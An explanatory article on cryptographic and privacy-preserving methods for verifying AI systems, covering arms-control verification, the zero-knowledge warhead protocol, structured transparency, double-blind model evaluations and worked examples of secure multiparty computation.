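# Cryptographic and privacy-preserving verification of AI systems in research before 2023

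## What had to be verified, and why disclosure stood in the way

Cryptographic and privacy-preserving verification of AI systems is the study of how a developer can prove facts about an AI system to an outsider, such as a regulator, a customer or a foreign government, without handing over the system. Four ideas dominated the field before 2023. Structured transparency is a way of arranging who can learn what from a body of information, and when. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own input secret. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing anything else. Proof-of-learning is a log of how a developer built a model, which an outsider checks by repeating some of the steps. A rival approach relied on specially designed chips instead of mathematics.

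### Why developers keep models secret

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that combines them with an input. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes weights as the values that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. A developer finds good values by training. The training program starts with arbitrary weights. It runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how wrong the answers are and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating these steps many thousands of times. Inference is the use of the finished model on a new input to get an output, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

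Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, but the result is a file. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that anyone who holds a model, its code or its data can reproduce and distribute them at negligible extra cost. An inspector who takes a copy of the weights therefore takes nearly everything the developer paid for. Fragments are valuable too, such as reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported that a flaw in an OpenAI process let researchers at Xint move these traces from one model to another. Such traces could make it cheaper to build a rival by distillation, which is training a new model on an existing model's output.

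Commercial loss is an old objection to inspection. In *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, Garfinkel (2021) cites agreements on chemical materials, under which inspectors visit private companies and put their confidential business information at risk. Armed forces have a further reason to refuse, because a rival that studies a weapon's software may learn how to defeat it. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) adds that competition over AI discourages states from even saying which of their systems contain it. Inspection also threatens privacy, because training data may include messages or medical records whose owners never agreed to an inspection. Inspecting the weights may expose some of that data too, since models can memorise passages from their training data.

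Some developers do publish their weights. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) that China has embraced the practice. Anyone can examine published weights, but publication does not establish what data the model was trained on or whether an online service that claims to run it really does.

### Transparency against security

Arms control faced the same difficulty long before AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rival states seldom agree to limit arms, even though arming is expensive and an agreement could often achieve the same outcome for less money. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state could always prove its good faith by allowing inspections. They argue that states resist inspections because inspectors who confirm that a base holds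 no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Suppose first that the arming state admits no inspectors. An agreement then survives only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here k is the cost of one period's secret effort to arm, λ is the chance that the effort succeeds, and G is what the state would gain by being armed. S is the value the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and δ is a discount factor below 1. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is what the cheater stands to lose, weighted by the chance that the cheating is discovered. With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, S = 1, G = 4 and k = 0.1, the temptation is 0.26. If satellites and spies have a 5 per cent chance of detecting the effort, the left side is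 only 0.13 and no agreement holds. At 50 per cent, it is about 0.50 and the agreement is viable.

Admitting inspectors raises τ, but it also gives the monitoring state information that would help it in a war. If the information helps enough, that state does better by breaking the agreement and attacking. When this second effect is strong, no degree of openness satisfies both sides. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War, which together made up almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The most successful agreement of the interwar years covered only large warships, which each navy could count by espionage.

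Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite this trade-off among the obstacles to military AI agreements. AI looks like a severe case. A foreign power can count warships in a harbour, but nobody can tell from outside what a set of weights does, and the most direct inspection, reading the file, gives the inspector a complete copy. Hardware is a partial exception. Brundage and colleagues note that chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and that each performs a finite, known number of operations per second. Whether politics can loosen the trade-off remains an open question in arms control generally. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible, some with light monitoring and some with intensive verification.

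In the model, openness is a single scale, so more assurance always means more exposure. The cryptographic research aimed to avoid this tradeoff by raising the chance of detection while revealing almost nothing more to the other side.

### Two meanings of verification

Mittelsteadt uses "AI verification" in the diplomatic sense, to mean determining whether countries' AI and AI systems comply with treaty obligations. He defines a verification mechanism as anything that secures compliance by discouraging or detecting illicit use. Computer scientists use "verification" to mean analysing whether software behaves as expected. In its strictest form, formal verification, they look for a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, given certain assumptions.

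The standards of success differ accordingly. Mittelsteadt borrows his from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who considered verification effective if it exposed a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Brundage and colleagues apply a similar standard to companies. Their "verifiable claims" are falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely, without having to establish certainty. Cryptographic verification combines the two senses by applying mathematical proof to a question of compliance. A perfect proof of the wrong statement is useless to a treaty inspector, so the choice of statement matters as much as the strength of the proof.

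Many experts had concluded that an AI inspection must cover the whole system, because an inspector who sees only part of it cannot rule out a forbidden program in the rest. Mittelsteadt instead proposed inspecting only selected components. Physicists working on nuclear disarmament had a stronger answer to the experts' view. They had designed a check in which the inspector sees all the measurements but learns no secrets.

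### The warhead protocol

Nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia counted missiles, submarines and bombers but did not verify the warheads themselves. An agreement to dismantle warheads would need some assurance that the object in the container is a real warhead. Measuring its radiation would give that assurance but also expose its design. Earlier proposals put an "information barrier" between the instrument and the inspector, a sealed electronic system that took the secret measurement and displayed only a pass or a fail. Each side had reason to distrust this system, because the owner might tamper with it and the inspector might use it to spy.

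Alexander Glaser of Princeton University, the cryptographer Boaz Barak and the fusion physicist Robert Goldston published an alternative in Nature, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The idea came from a lunch where a computer scientist told Glaser that cryptographers already had a name for his problem. A companion paper by the same three, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), sets out the steps. The inspector picks a reference warhead at random from a deployment site, where fakes are least likely. The owner, called the host, then has to show that every other item matches it. A neutron source shines through each item onto an array of detectors. The detectors have no electronics that could be corrupted, and are filled with a gel in which neutrons leave bubbles that can be counted.

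Before the inspection, the two sides agree on a number, Nmax, which is roughly what a detector would count with nothing in the beam. The host knows the warhead's design, so it can calculate how many bubbles each detector should collect behind a genuine item. The host then privately exposes each detector to enough neutrons to make up the difference between that count and Nmax. This preload is the "complement" of the expected reading. The values below are invented for illustration, except for the Nmax of 1,000, which Glaser and colleagues used in their simulations.

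| Detector position | Expected reading, genuine item | Preload | Total, genuine item | Reading, fake item | Total, fake item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 380 | 1,080 |
| 2 | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,050 |
| 3 | 420 | 580 | 1,000 | 420 | 1,000 |

A genuine item gives a count of 1,000 at every detector. The inspector knew that number beforehand and so learns nothing about the warhead's shape or material. A fake makes some counts differ from 1,000. Counts also vary at random, here by about 32 either way (the square root of 1,000), so a single reading of 1,080 would prove little, and the inspector has to consider many detectors together. Glaser and colleagues simulated a fraud that replaced tungsten rings with lead ones. They found that 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch the fake more than 99 per cent of the time, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent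 of genuine items for a second test.

The host could still try to cheat with the preloads. A fake that reads 380 in position 1 would pass with a preload of 620 instead of 700. The host must therefore supply the detectors in pairs, and the inspector chooses which of the two goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the item under test. Suppose the host prepares one detector at 620 for the fake and one at 700 for the reference. If the inspector assigns them as the host hopes, both end at 1,000. If she swaps them, the reference shows 920 and the fake 1,080. Random noise aside, the host has a 1 in 2 chance of passing with one pair and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. Giving both detectors the same false preload always fails, because the reference warhead then gives the wrong total.

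In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel instead of warheads. They arranged the cubes under a cover and recorded the neutrons on seven preloaded detectors. An identical arrangement produced a flat result. The experiment clearly exposed three altered patterns, in which the team had swapped the cubes from left to right, added a steel cube or removed one. A fourth alteration, which replaced one steel cube with aluminium, was harder to detect. Chance alone would give such a reading with a probability of about 1.3 per cent, and the team recommended a tighter criterion or repeated tests for differences that small.

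The protocol proves that two objects match, but it cannot prove that the reference is a warhead. That depends on how the inspector chose the reference and on unbroken custody afterwards. Reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories (2015) noted the difficulty of tracking the reference between inspections, though they thought the last-minute choice of preloads was a valuable idea in its own right. Steve Fetter, a former White House official, called the approach elegant in the laboratory's own announcement, *Physicists developing novel technique that could facilitate nuclear disarmament* (2014), and said the main question was whether it could work in practice. A 2023 paper, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, stated that nobody had yet fully formulated an optimal protocol. The principle relevant to AI is that a check can establish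 one fact without revealing anything else.

### The vocabulary of proofs

Cryptographers' terms for such checks fit the warhead case closely. The host is the prover, who makes a claim, and the inspector is the verifier, who checks it. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace zero-knowledge proofs to work by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. The definition of a zero-knowledge proof has three parts.

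Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim will convince the verifier with high probability. Soundness means that a prover with a false claim will fail with high probability, whatever the prover does. Philippe and colleagues work through an example in which a cheating host offers nine fakes alongside one real reference, with nine preloads matched to the fakes and one to the reference. The inspector assigns the ten sets at random, so the reference gets its matching set one time in ten. Otherwise there is a mismatch, and if noise hides a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the host's total chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Repeating the test makes this chance as small as the verifier likes.

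Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the claim is true. A good test is whether the verifier could have produced the same data alone. An inspector who expects random counts around 1,000 could have generated such counts, so receiving them gives the inspector no new information. Ordinary proofs rarely pass this test. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), an earlier paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, points out that the natural way to show that a number is not prime is to write down its factors, which reveals more than the claim. A zero-knowledge proof would convince the verifier that factors exist while keeping them secret.

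A prover could also change the facts halfway through. A commitment prevents this by having the prover publish, in advance, a short fingerprint that binds the prover to hidden data. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. Garfinkel lists the properties that matter: anyone can easily recompute the code from the file, a slight change to the file gives a very different code, and finding a second file with the same code is impractically hard. A developer could publish the hash of a model's weights in January and, if a court later ordered the weights released, anyone could confirm that they were the same ones. When the hidden data is easy to guess, the prover first mixes in a long random number so that an outsider can't find the data by hashing every likely guess and comparing.

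A developer may want to commit to millions of items and later reveal just one. The developer can do this with a Merkle tree, hashing each item, then hashing the results in pairs, and repeating the pairing until one hash remains. To prove that one item was among 1,024, the developer shows the item and ten hashes. A matching hash shows that a file has not changed, but it is not evidence that the contents are true or that anyone used them.

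Most cryptographic methods also require arithmetic on whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's first design, in 2012, used a limit of 8. A detector that starts at a secret random value of 5 and adds a reading of 4 shows 9 − 8 = 1, and a person who does not know the 5 learns nothing about the 4. Cryptographers usually choose a prime number as the limit because it allows division by any number except zero.

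Weights are fractions, so a developer must first scale and round them to whole numbers. With a small prime of 10,007 and a scale of 100, a weight of −0.25 becomes −25, which wraps around to 9,982, and an input of 1.5 becomes 150. Their product, 9,982 × 150, leaves a remainder of 6,257 when divided by 10,007. Numbers above half the prime represent negatives, so 6,257 represents −3,750, and undoing the two scalings correctly gives −0.375. A weight of 0.37 gives a wrong answer, because its product with the same input is 5,550, which is more than half of 10,007 and so represents −4,457. Practical schemes use much larger primes and scale the results down as they go. A proof about the rounded model is not a proof about the original, so an examiner relying on it should test the rounded version.

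All of this takes time. Overhead is how many times longer a computation takes as a result of making it private or provable. Garfinkel put the overhead of training a deep learning model under the most efficient secure multiparty protocols at about a thousand, which would turn a one-day job into one of nearly three years. He also noted that computing power and bandwidth had historically grown about a hundredfold per decade. That growth would offset a thousandfold overhead in about fifteen years if models stayed the same size, but they have grown.

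### Three claims about a model

Three claims about an AI system cover much of what a regulator or a rival state would most want to know, and they differ in what must stay secret. W denotes the weights.

Claim A is that the deployed model is the one an examiner tested. A company might submit a cautious model for approval and then sell access to another, so it must show that each output y came from running the approved W on the user's input x. A published hash of W identifies the approved file but does not show that the company's servers are running it. Garfinkel describes a related scheme by Joshua Kroll in which zero-knowledge proofs let an auditor confirm that a public agency uses the algorithm the auditor approved, without seeing the personal data or the decisions.

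Claim B is that the developer trained the model on the declared data with the declared amount of computing. An agreement might forbid certain data, such as stolen medical records, or limit the computing used for any one model. The prover must show that W is what the declared training process yields from the declared data, and that the developer used no other data or computing. The second part is the hard one, because a log can show that some training took place but cannot rule out more training elsewhere. Garfinkel warns that zero-knowledge proofs are no stronger than ordinary evidence here, because proving that something does not exist anywhere in a country is much harder than proving that it does. Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one laboratory measure the computing power used for a single project in great detail, as a first step towards claims of this kind that outsiders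 could compare.

Claim C is that the model stays below a limit on a test whose questions must also remain secret. For example, an examiner might have 100 questions on how to make a dangerous pathogen and require that a model answer fewer than 20 correctly. The examiner cannot share the questions, because some may be hazardous in themselves and a developer who saw them could train the model to fail those 100 while keeping the underlying ability. The developer will not share W. Unlike claims A and B, where only one party has secrets, claim C requires two parties with secrets to arrive at a single score that both can trust. That score is of little use unless claim A also holds, because a developer could submit one model to the test and deploy another.

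## Structured transparency: deciding who may learn what

Before an examiner can run a secret test on a developer's secret model, the two sides have to agree on what each will learn. The examiner might learn the score or only whether the model passed, and the developer might or might not learn the same thing. Structured transparency is the general name for arrangements like this. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) used the term for the goal of allowing productive uses of information without allowing misuse. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) expressed the goal as three questions: who may learn a given fact, when they may learn it, and how they may then use it.

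In a secret ballot, for example, the public learns the totals and observers can check the count, but nobody learns how a neighbour voted. More openness about the totals does not require less privacy for voters, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, every gain in assurance exposes more information.

### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of blog posts about encrypted neural networks. In early 2017 Andrew Trask, a machine-learning researcher who later became a doctoral student at Oxford, published "Building Safe A.I.", which combined deep learning with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data it cannot read. That April, Dahl (2017), in *Private Deep Learning with MPC*, used secure multiparty computation instead. He trained very small networks on simple logical functions, dividing the work among three parties assumed not to collude. In June, Trask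 (2017), in *Safe crime detection*, proposed surveillance by encrypted neural networks that would expose criminals while leaving everyone else's data unread, and built a prototype that detected spam.

Trask's nonprofit, OpenMined, dates from the same year and develops open-source software for such computations. At a 2018 conference, Trask demonstrated how to train a network while both the data and the model stayed encrypted. Ben Garfinkel, whose survey of cryptographic technologies appeared in 2021, was giving talks on the same subject in Oxford. *How Cryptography Could Enable Privacy-Preserving Surveillance* (Heston, 2019) drew on both men's work and compared the idea to a bomb-sniffing dog, which can detect explosives in a bag without anyone opening it.

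The 2020 paper came out of years of discussion around OpenMined and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, suggested the name. The underlying view of privacy came from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose theory of contextual integrity holds that people care less about restricting information than about whether it flows in ways that suit the setting. OpenMined's *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity* illustrates this with medical facts, which patients share with a doctor but would not want an insurer to have. Nissenbaum's theory helps decide which flows are appropriate, and structured transparency is about how to bring about a chosen flow and prevent the others.

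### Copying, bundling and oversight

One of the three obstacles Trask and colleagues named is the copy problem. Whoever receives information can pass it on or use it for something else, and the sender has no technical means of stopping them. A developer who lets an inspector copy the weights then relies on the inspector's promises.

The bundling problem is that a fact someone needs often comes attached to facts they do not need. Bluemke and colleagues use the example of a driver's licence in a bar. The barman needs to know only that the customer is old enough, but he also sees her address and full date of birth. She cannot show him only the date, because it proves nothing without the photograph and the rest of the card. Model weights are an extreme case, because learning one fact about a model's behaviour may require access to all of them.

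The usual remedy for both problems is a trusted third party, such as an auditor who reads everything and reports only the conclusion. This creates the recursive oversight problem, because the auditor now knows more than anyone else and must be overseen in turn. An inspectorate that held every large developer's weights would also be a very attractive target for thieves.

Technical methods that extract one fact and leave the rest hidden can solve the bundling and oversight problems, but not the copying problem. For copying, a designer can at best reduce the amount of information available to copy.

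### The five components

The framework divides control of an information flow into five components. Bluemke and colleagues illustrate them by comparing the data to a letter and the computation to its delivery.

Input privacy means that someone can process information without being able to read it. An envelope provides this for a letter, since the postman can deliver it unopened. Computing on hidden information is harder, but homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation both allow it. Homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for simple tasks, while multiparty computation needs less computation but many more messages between the parties. A secure enclave, an isolated part of a chip, is another option. In federated learning, the data stays at each hospital or on each phone, and the training program goes to it.

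Output privacy limits what the recipient of a result can work out about the inputs. A letter writer achieves it by leaving things out. With statistics, leaving out the raw data may not be enough. Suppose a firm with ten employees publishes their average salary as 50,000, and after one of them leaves it publishes an average of 48,000 for the other nine. The total has fallen from 500,000 to 432,000, so the person who left earned 68,000. The main defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each published result. If two datasets D and D′ differ in one person's record, then for every possible result

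P(result from D) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′).

The publisher chooses ε. A value near zero makes it hard to tell from the result whether a given person's record was in the data, but it requires more noise. Each release uses up part of a total allowance, which practitioners call the privacy budget.

Input verification lets a recipient check that information came from a trusted source or has a stated property. Handwritten signatures do this for letters, and digital signatures do it for files. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm a single attribute of a signed record, so the customer in the bar could prove she is old enough to drink without showing her date of birth. Trask and colleagues thought these tools were perhaps the most promising of all and the least used.

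Output verification lets a recipient check that the processing was correct. OpenMined gives the example of an accountant checking that a tax return follows from the accounts, though output verification aims to do this without reading the accounts. Bluemke and colleagues compare it to a wax seal, which shows that nobody tampered with a letter. That comparison is looser, because a letter should arrive unchanged, while a useful computation turns its inputs into something new. The Open University's online course page *Structured Transparency* rates output verification as harder than input verification and describes the methods as still in development.

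Flow governance determines who can change the rules. Bluemke and colleagues illustrate this with a letter shipped in a safe with a combination lock. The Open University's version has a separate lock for each interested party, so nobody can alter the arrangement alone. Trusts, escrow accounts and safety-deposit boxes have long served this purpose. Secure multiparty computation can enforce flow governance technically, because several parties who each hold a piece of the data must cooperate to run the computation.

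Many flows need only some of the components. One example in the 2020 paper is smart electricity meters, whose detailed readings can reveal when a household is at home and even which television channel it is watching. The energy company needs only the results of certain calculations, and nobody has a reason to falsify the readings. This flow therefore needs input privacy, output privacy and flow governance, but neither kind of verification.

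### Openness, secrecy and privacy law

Publishing a model's weights is the simplest form of transparency, but it does not limit who learns what. Bluemke and colleagues point out that after an open release the developer cannot check how people use the model and has no technical way to stop dangerous uses. A licence may allow the developer to sue, but only after the harm has occurred and only if the developer hears about it. They also cite researcher Elizabeth Seger's argument that when a single company releases a dual-use model, it makes a major governance decision for everyone.

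Complete secrecy avoids these problems but leaves outsiders with only the developer's word. Structured transparency instead requires that a named party learn a specific fact and be able to rely on it.

Access through an online interface falls between the two. Users send questions to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Toby Shevlane calls this structured access. Bluemke and colleagues say that it solves the copy and bundling problems, which is true of the weights. It does not protect an examiner's secret questions, because they go to the developer, who can copy them.

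Privacy law overlaps with structured transparency but has a different scope. Data-protection law covers information about people, while the secrets in an AI inspection are mostly weights and test questions. The law also works largely through duties and penalties, which may deter misuse of a copy but cannot prevent it. Structured transparency does not replace legal duties, however, since a company could perfectly encrypt data it should never have collected. The Open University's course warns that privacy technologies do not settle whether an information flow is ethical, and that principles such as collecting no more data than necessary still apply.

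### From credit scores to AI models

In 2020, Trask and colleagues illustrated structured transparency with examples from data privacy rather than the inspection of frontier models. Besides smart meters, they discussed research data and credit scoring. A hospital could let a researcher learn the average weight of newborns, or how well a neural network reads its scans, without handing over any records. An outside auditor could test a bank's credit-scoring formula for unfairness while the formula stayed secret. The credit example is the closest to an AI inspection, because it involves a secret algorithm and an outsider with reason to doubt its owner.

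In March 2023, Bluemke and colleagues described uses of structured transparency in AI governance. Outside researchers could evaluate a proprietary model without being able to copy it. A public registry could list audited models, and customers could get cryptographic evidence that the answers they receive come from the listed version (claim A, that the deployed model is the one an examiner tested). The developer of an educational app, for instance, would want to know that its supplier's model had passed an audit for use with children. A therapy chatbot could be monitored without anyone reading the conversations, and institutions that had pooled data or computing power could govern the resulting model together. The paper also called for open, compatible standards so that no single company would own the auditing system.

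All of this was still a research programme, not a description of practice. Bluemke and colleagues noted that the field lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use.

### A secret test, component by component

Claim C, that a model answers fewer than 20 of 100 secret questions correctly, needs all five components.

Input privacy has to hide the model's weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the developer. Arrangements for outside testing have tended to protect the developer better. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need protection too, because without it outsiders can't fully trust that an evaluation was independent or that its results are sound.

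Output privacy concerns what can be inferred from the score. A single total score reveals little, but an examiner who could run the test repeatedly with one question at a time would learn which questions the model can answer. If the examiner also received the full answers, enough of them could help to build a copy of the model by distillation. The developer could also exploit repeated tests by submitting slightly different versions of the model and keeping whichever scored lowest.

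Input verification must establish that the tested weights belong to the model on sale. The developer also needs some assurance, since it cannot see the questions and might suspect the examiner of probing for trade secrets. The examiner could commit to the questions in advance and let someone both sides trust read them, although this brings back the oversight problem on a smaller scale.

Output verification must show that the score follows from those weights, those questions and the agreed marking scheme. A multiple-choice test makes this easier because marking written answers would require a second program that both sides accept.

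Flow governance should ensure that neither side can change the pass mark, repeat the test or publish the result without the other's consent.

The table shows what each of the techniques in later sections would contribute to this one test, with differential privacy added for comparison.

| Technique | Input privacy | Output privacy | Input verification | Output verification | Flow governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
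| Secure multiparty computation | Yes, unless the parties collude | No | No | Only in versions that detect cheating | Yes, since the parties must cooperate |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Hides the weights but not the questions | No | Yes, against a published commitment | Yes | No |
| Proof-of-learning | No | No | Partly, as evidence of how the weights arose | No | No |
| Secure enclave with remote attestation | Yes, if the chip is sound | No | Only if the program checks the weights' hash | Yes, if the chip is sound | Partly, by running only approved code |
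| Differential privacy | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Only differential privacy provides output privacy, and it works poorly with a pass mark. If the examiner sets ε at 0.5 to hide the result on any single question, the standard method adds noise that typically moves the score by two or three points. A model that answered 19 questions correctly would then appear to have scored 20 or more about 30 per cent of the time. Limiting the number of runs is a cruder protection, but it leaves the score exact.

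No technique in the table can show the examiner whether the 100 questions measure the danger well, or whether the developer trained the model to do badly on questions of that type. The techniques also cannot reveal a second model that the developer never submitted.

### Two objections

In March 2024 Trask and his co-authors, now including Drexler, revised the paper under the title *Structured transparency*. The revision describes the goal more practically, as being able to reduce the risks and costs of collaboration by defining and enforcing precise flows of information. It also adds the edit problem, which Bluemke and colleagues had described in 2023. In this problem, a recipient cannot tell whether the sender altered information before passing it on. For example, a customer who receives an audited model may want proof that nobody has changed it since the audit.

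The largest change is that the copy problem became central, and the authors say nobody can solve it. The problem grows quickly with the number of participants. If each of n parties shares data with all the others, a recipient might misuse a copy in any of n(n − 1) relationships, or 2 for two parties and 90 for ten. Encryption does not help once the intended recipient has the information. *The limits of cryptographic privacy* (Narula, 2025) gives the example of an encrypted chat with disappearing messages, which one participant photographs and shares.

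Structured transparency keeps the information that people can copy to a minimum. An examiner who learns only that a model scored below 20 can share that result but nothing else. This works well when the result is harmless to reveal. But a score showing that a model has dangerous knowledge of pathogens is harmful to reveal, because thieves can use it to identify a model worth stealing, even if the questions and weights stay hidden.

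Trask and colleagues also concede that a precise information flow can serve a bad purpose. In their example, a malicious company trains an algorithm on people's fully encrypted online activity, applies differential privacy to the results and then uses what it has learned to manipulate the same people. The company would have satisfied both input and output privacy. Trask and colleagues call the tools morally agnostic and say that one must always ask for whom a flow is ideal. Heston, an early enthusiast, was less cautious. He thought that privacy-preserving surveillance could be "incontrovertibly good", though he accepted that a concealed process would do harm if the algorithm were biased. Narula argues that people who work on privacy technology talk too little about its possible dystopian outcomes, and that the technology probably needs thoughtful policy alongside it.

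Flow governance should prevent such abuse, but it protects only those who have a say in the rules. Bluemke and colleagues define it as a guarantee for each party "with concern/standing", but the framework has no method for deciding who has standing. In practice, the system's owner has usually decided. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, found that in every deployment of OpenMined's software by then, the model's owner could approve or refuse each research question. They suggested legislation as a backstop and cited a proposed US law that would require social media companies to open internal data to researchers vetted by the National Science Foundation.

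### Security, treaties and recent trials

Drexler has since applied the idea to national security in an essay called *Security without Dystopia*. He argues that a monitoring system can restrict its own use, so there is no need to choose between invasive monitoring and leaving threats undetected. For example, the system can allow only a fixed number of queries or only queries about a named case, open records for a limited period, and require several keyholders to approve anything sensitive. He imagines AI systems that search rich data inside a sealed environment and report only specific threats to human investigators, who would need substantial evidence to unlock more.

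He finds precedents in arms-control agreements between Washington and Moscow, which provided structured transparency without cryptography. They allowed surveillance flights over military sites and inspections of missile sites. They also restricted how often the flights took place, what sensors the aircraft carried, and the frequency and scope of the inspections. These agreements weaken the assumption that openness between rivals varies along a single scale, but they do not refute Coe and Vaynman's argument, since a limited inspection can still reveal something useful for an attack. Drexler acknowledges that larger systems are more complex, have more points of failure and are harder to trust. His sealed AI monitor would also need overseers, because somebody has to decide what counts as a threat.

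OpenMined has applied the framework to real systems through PySyft, a software library that lets an outsider submit a calculation for the data's owner to approve and run. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes how the nonprofit used PySyft with EleutherAI, an AI research group, to let outsiders examine a non-public training dataset. This bears on claim B, about what a developer trained a model on, but only for the dataset examined.

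The closest match to claim C came in August 2026, when Google DeepMind let two outside evaluators, the auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, test its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model with unreleased prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the weights and prompts were combined inside secure enclaves, so the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried a similar arrangement with an old public model and public biology questions. Beers and Toner concluded from that trial that the basic research was complete and only engineering remained. The 2026 tests support that conclusion for a small commercial model, but the largest models have not yet been tested this way.

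*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the method chiefly as a way to keep test questions from developers, so that a model cannot have seen them in advance. In the framework's terms, the enclaves supplied input privacy for both sides, and PySyft's approval step supplied some flow governance. The arrangement did not by itself show that the model in the enclave was the one Google's customers use. The enclaves also ran in Google's own cloud, so the company under test operated the machines.

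## Secure multiparty computation: testing a model that nobody hands over

In secure multiparty computation (MPC), the developer and the examiner each use their own computers, exchange messages that look random to the recipient, and learn an agreed result at the end. They need no special chip or trusted cloud. Under the definition in *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), no party learns more about the others' inputs than it could infer from the result alone. Garfinkel traces the idea to a 1982 paper by the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who posed the millionaires' problem of how two rich people can find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Cryptographers have since shown that MPC can compute any joint function of private inputs, for any number of parties. In principle, an examiner can therefore run a secret test on a secret model, and most of the research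 before 2023 went into making this efficient enough to use.

### Splitting numbers into shares

Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking pieces called shares. Suppose a model has a single weight, 7, the examiner's test has a single input, 5, and all arithmetic wraps around at 101. The developer picks 60 at random, keeps it, and sends the examiner 48, because 60 + 48 = 108, which wraps around to 7. The examiner keeps 16 and sends the developer 90, because 90 + 16 = 106, which wraps around to 5. The examiner can't learn anything about the weight from 48, because the developer's share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. If it were 60, the weight would be 7, and if it were 61, the weight would be 8.

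The two sides can add the secrets without exchanging any messages. The developer adds 60 and 90 to get 49 after wrapping, the examiner adds 48 and 16 to get 64, and 49 + 64 wraps around to 12, which is 7 + 5. Multiplying is harder because the product of (60 + 48) and (90 + 16) includes terms such as 60 × 16, whose factors belong to different people. In 1991 the cryptographer Donald Beaver published a solution. Before the test, someone prepares two random numbers and their product, here 3, 4 and 12, and gives each side a share of each.

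| Value | Developer's share | Examiner's share | Sum, wrapped at 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| Input x | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| Random a | 50 | 54 | 3 |
| Random b | 30 | 75 | 4 |
| Product c = ab | 70 | 43 | 12 |

The two sides now use a to mask w and b to mask x. For the weight, the developer announces 60 − 50 = 10 and the examiner announces 48 − 54 = −6, which wraps around to 95. The sum of 10 and 95 wraps around to 4, which is w − a. For the input, they announce 60 and 42, whose sum wraps around to 1, which is x − b. Both sides now know w − a and x − b, but since neither knows a or b, they can't learn anything about w or x from these numbers.

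The product follows from ordinary algebra:

wx = (4 + a)(1 + b) = 4 × 1 + 4b + a + c.

Each side computes 4b + a + c on its own shares, and one side, here the developer, also adds 4 × 1. The developer gets 4 + 4 × 30 + 50 + 70 = 244, which wraps around to 42. The examiner gets 4 × 75 + 54 + 43 = 397, which wraps around to 94. The two results add up to 136, which wraps around to 35, the correct product of 7 and 5.

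In a real network, the two sides would carry the 42 and the 94 into the next layer as shares and combine shares only to reveal the final result. An examiner who saw the 35 could divide it by 5 to get the weight, and no protocol can prevent that, because the result itself reveals the weight.

Each triple can be used for only one multiplication. If the same mask of 3 also hid a weight of 20, the two sides would announce 4 and 17, revealing that the two weights differ by exactly 13. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) forbids reusing masks for this reason, so every run of the model uses up a fresh stock of random numbers. A dealer whom both sides trust can supply the stock, or the two sides can build it together with slower cryptography. This preparation can take far longer than the test itself. SecureML, a system from 2017, took 4.88 seconds to classify one handwritten digit, and 4.7 of those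 seconds were preparation.

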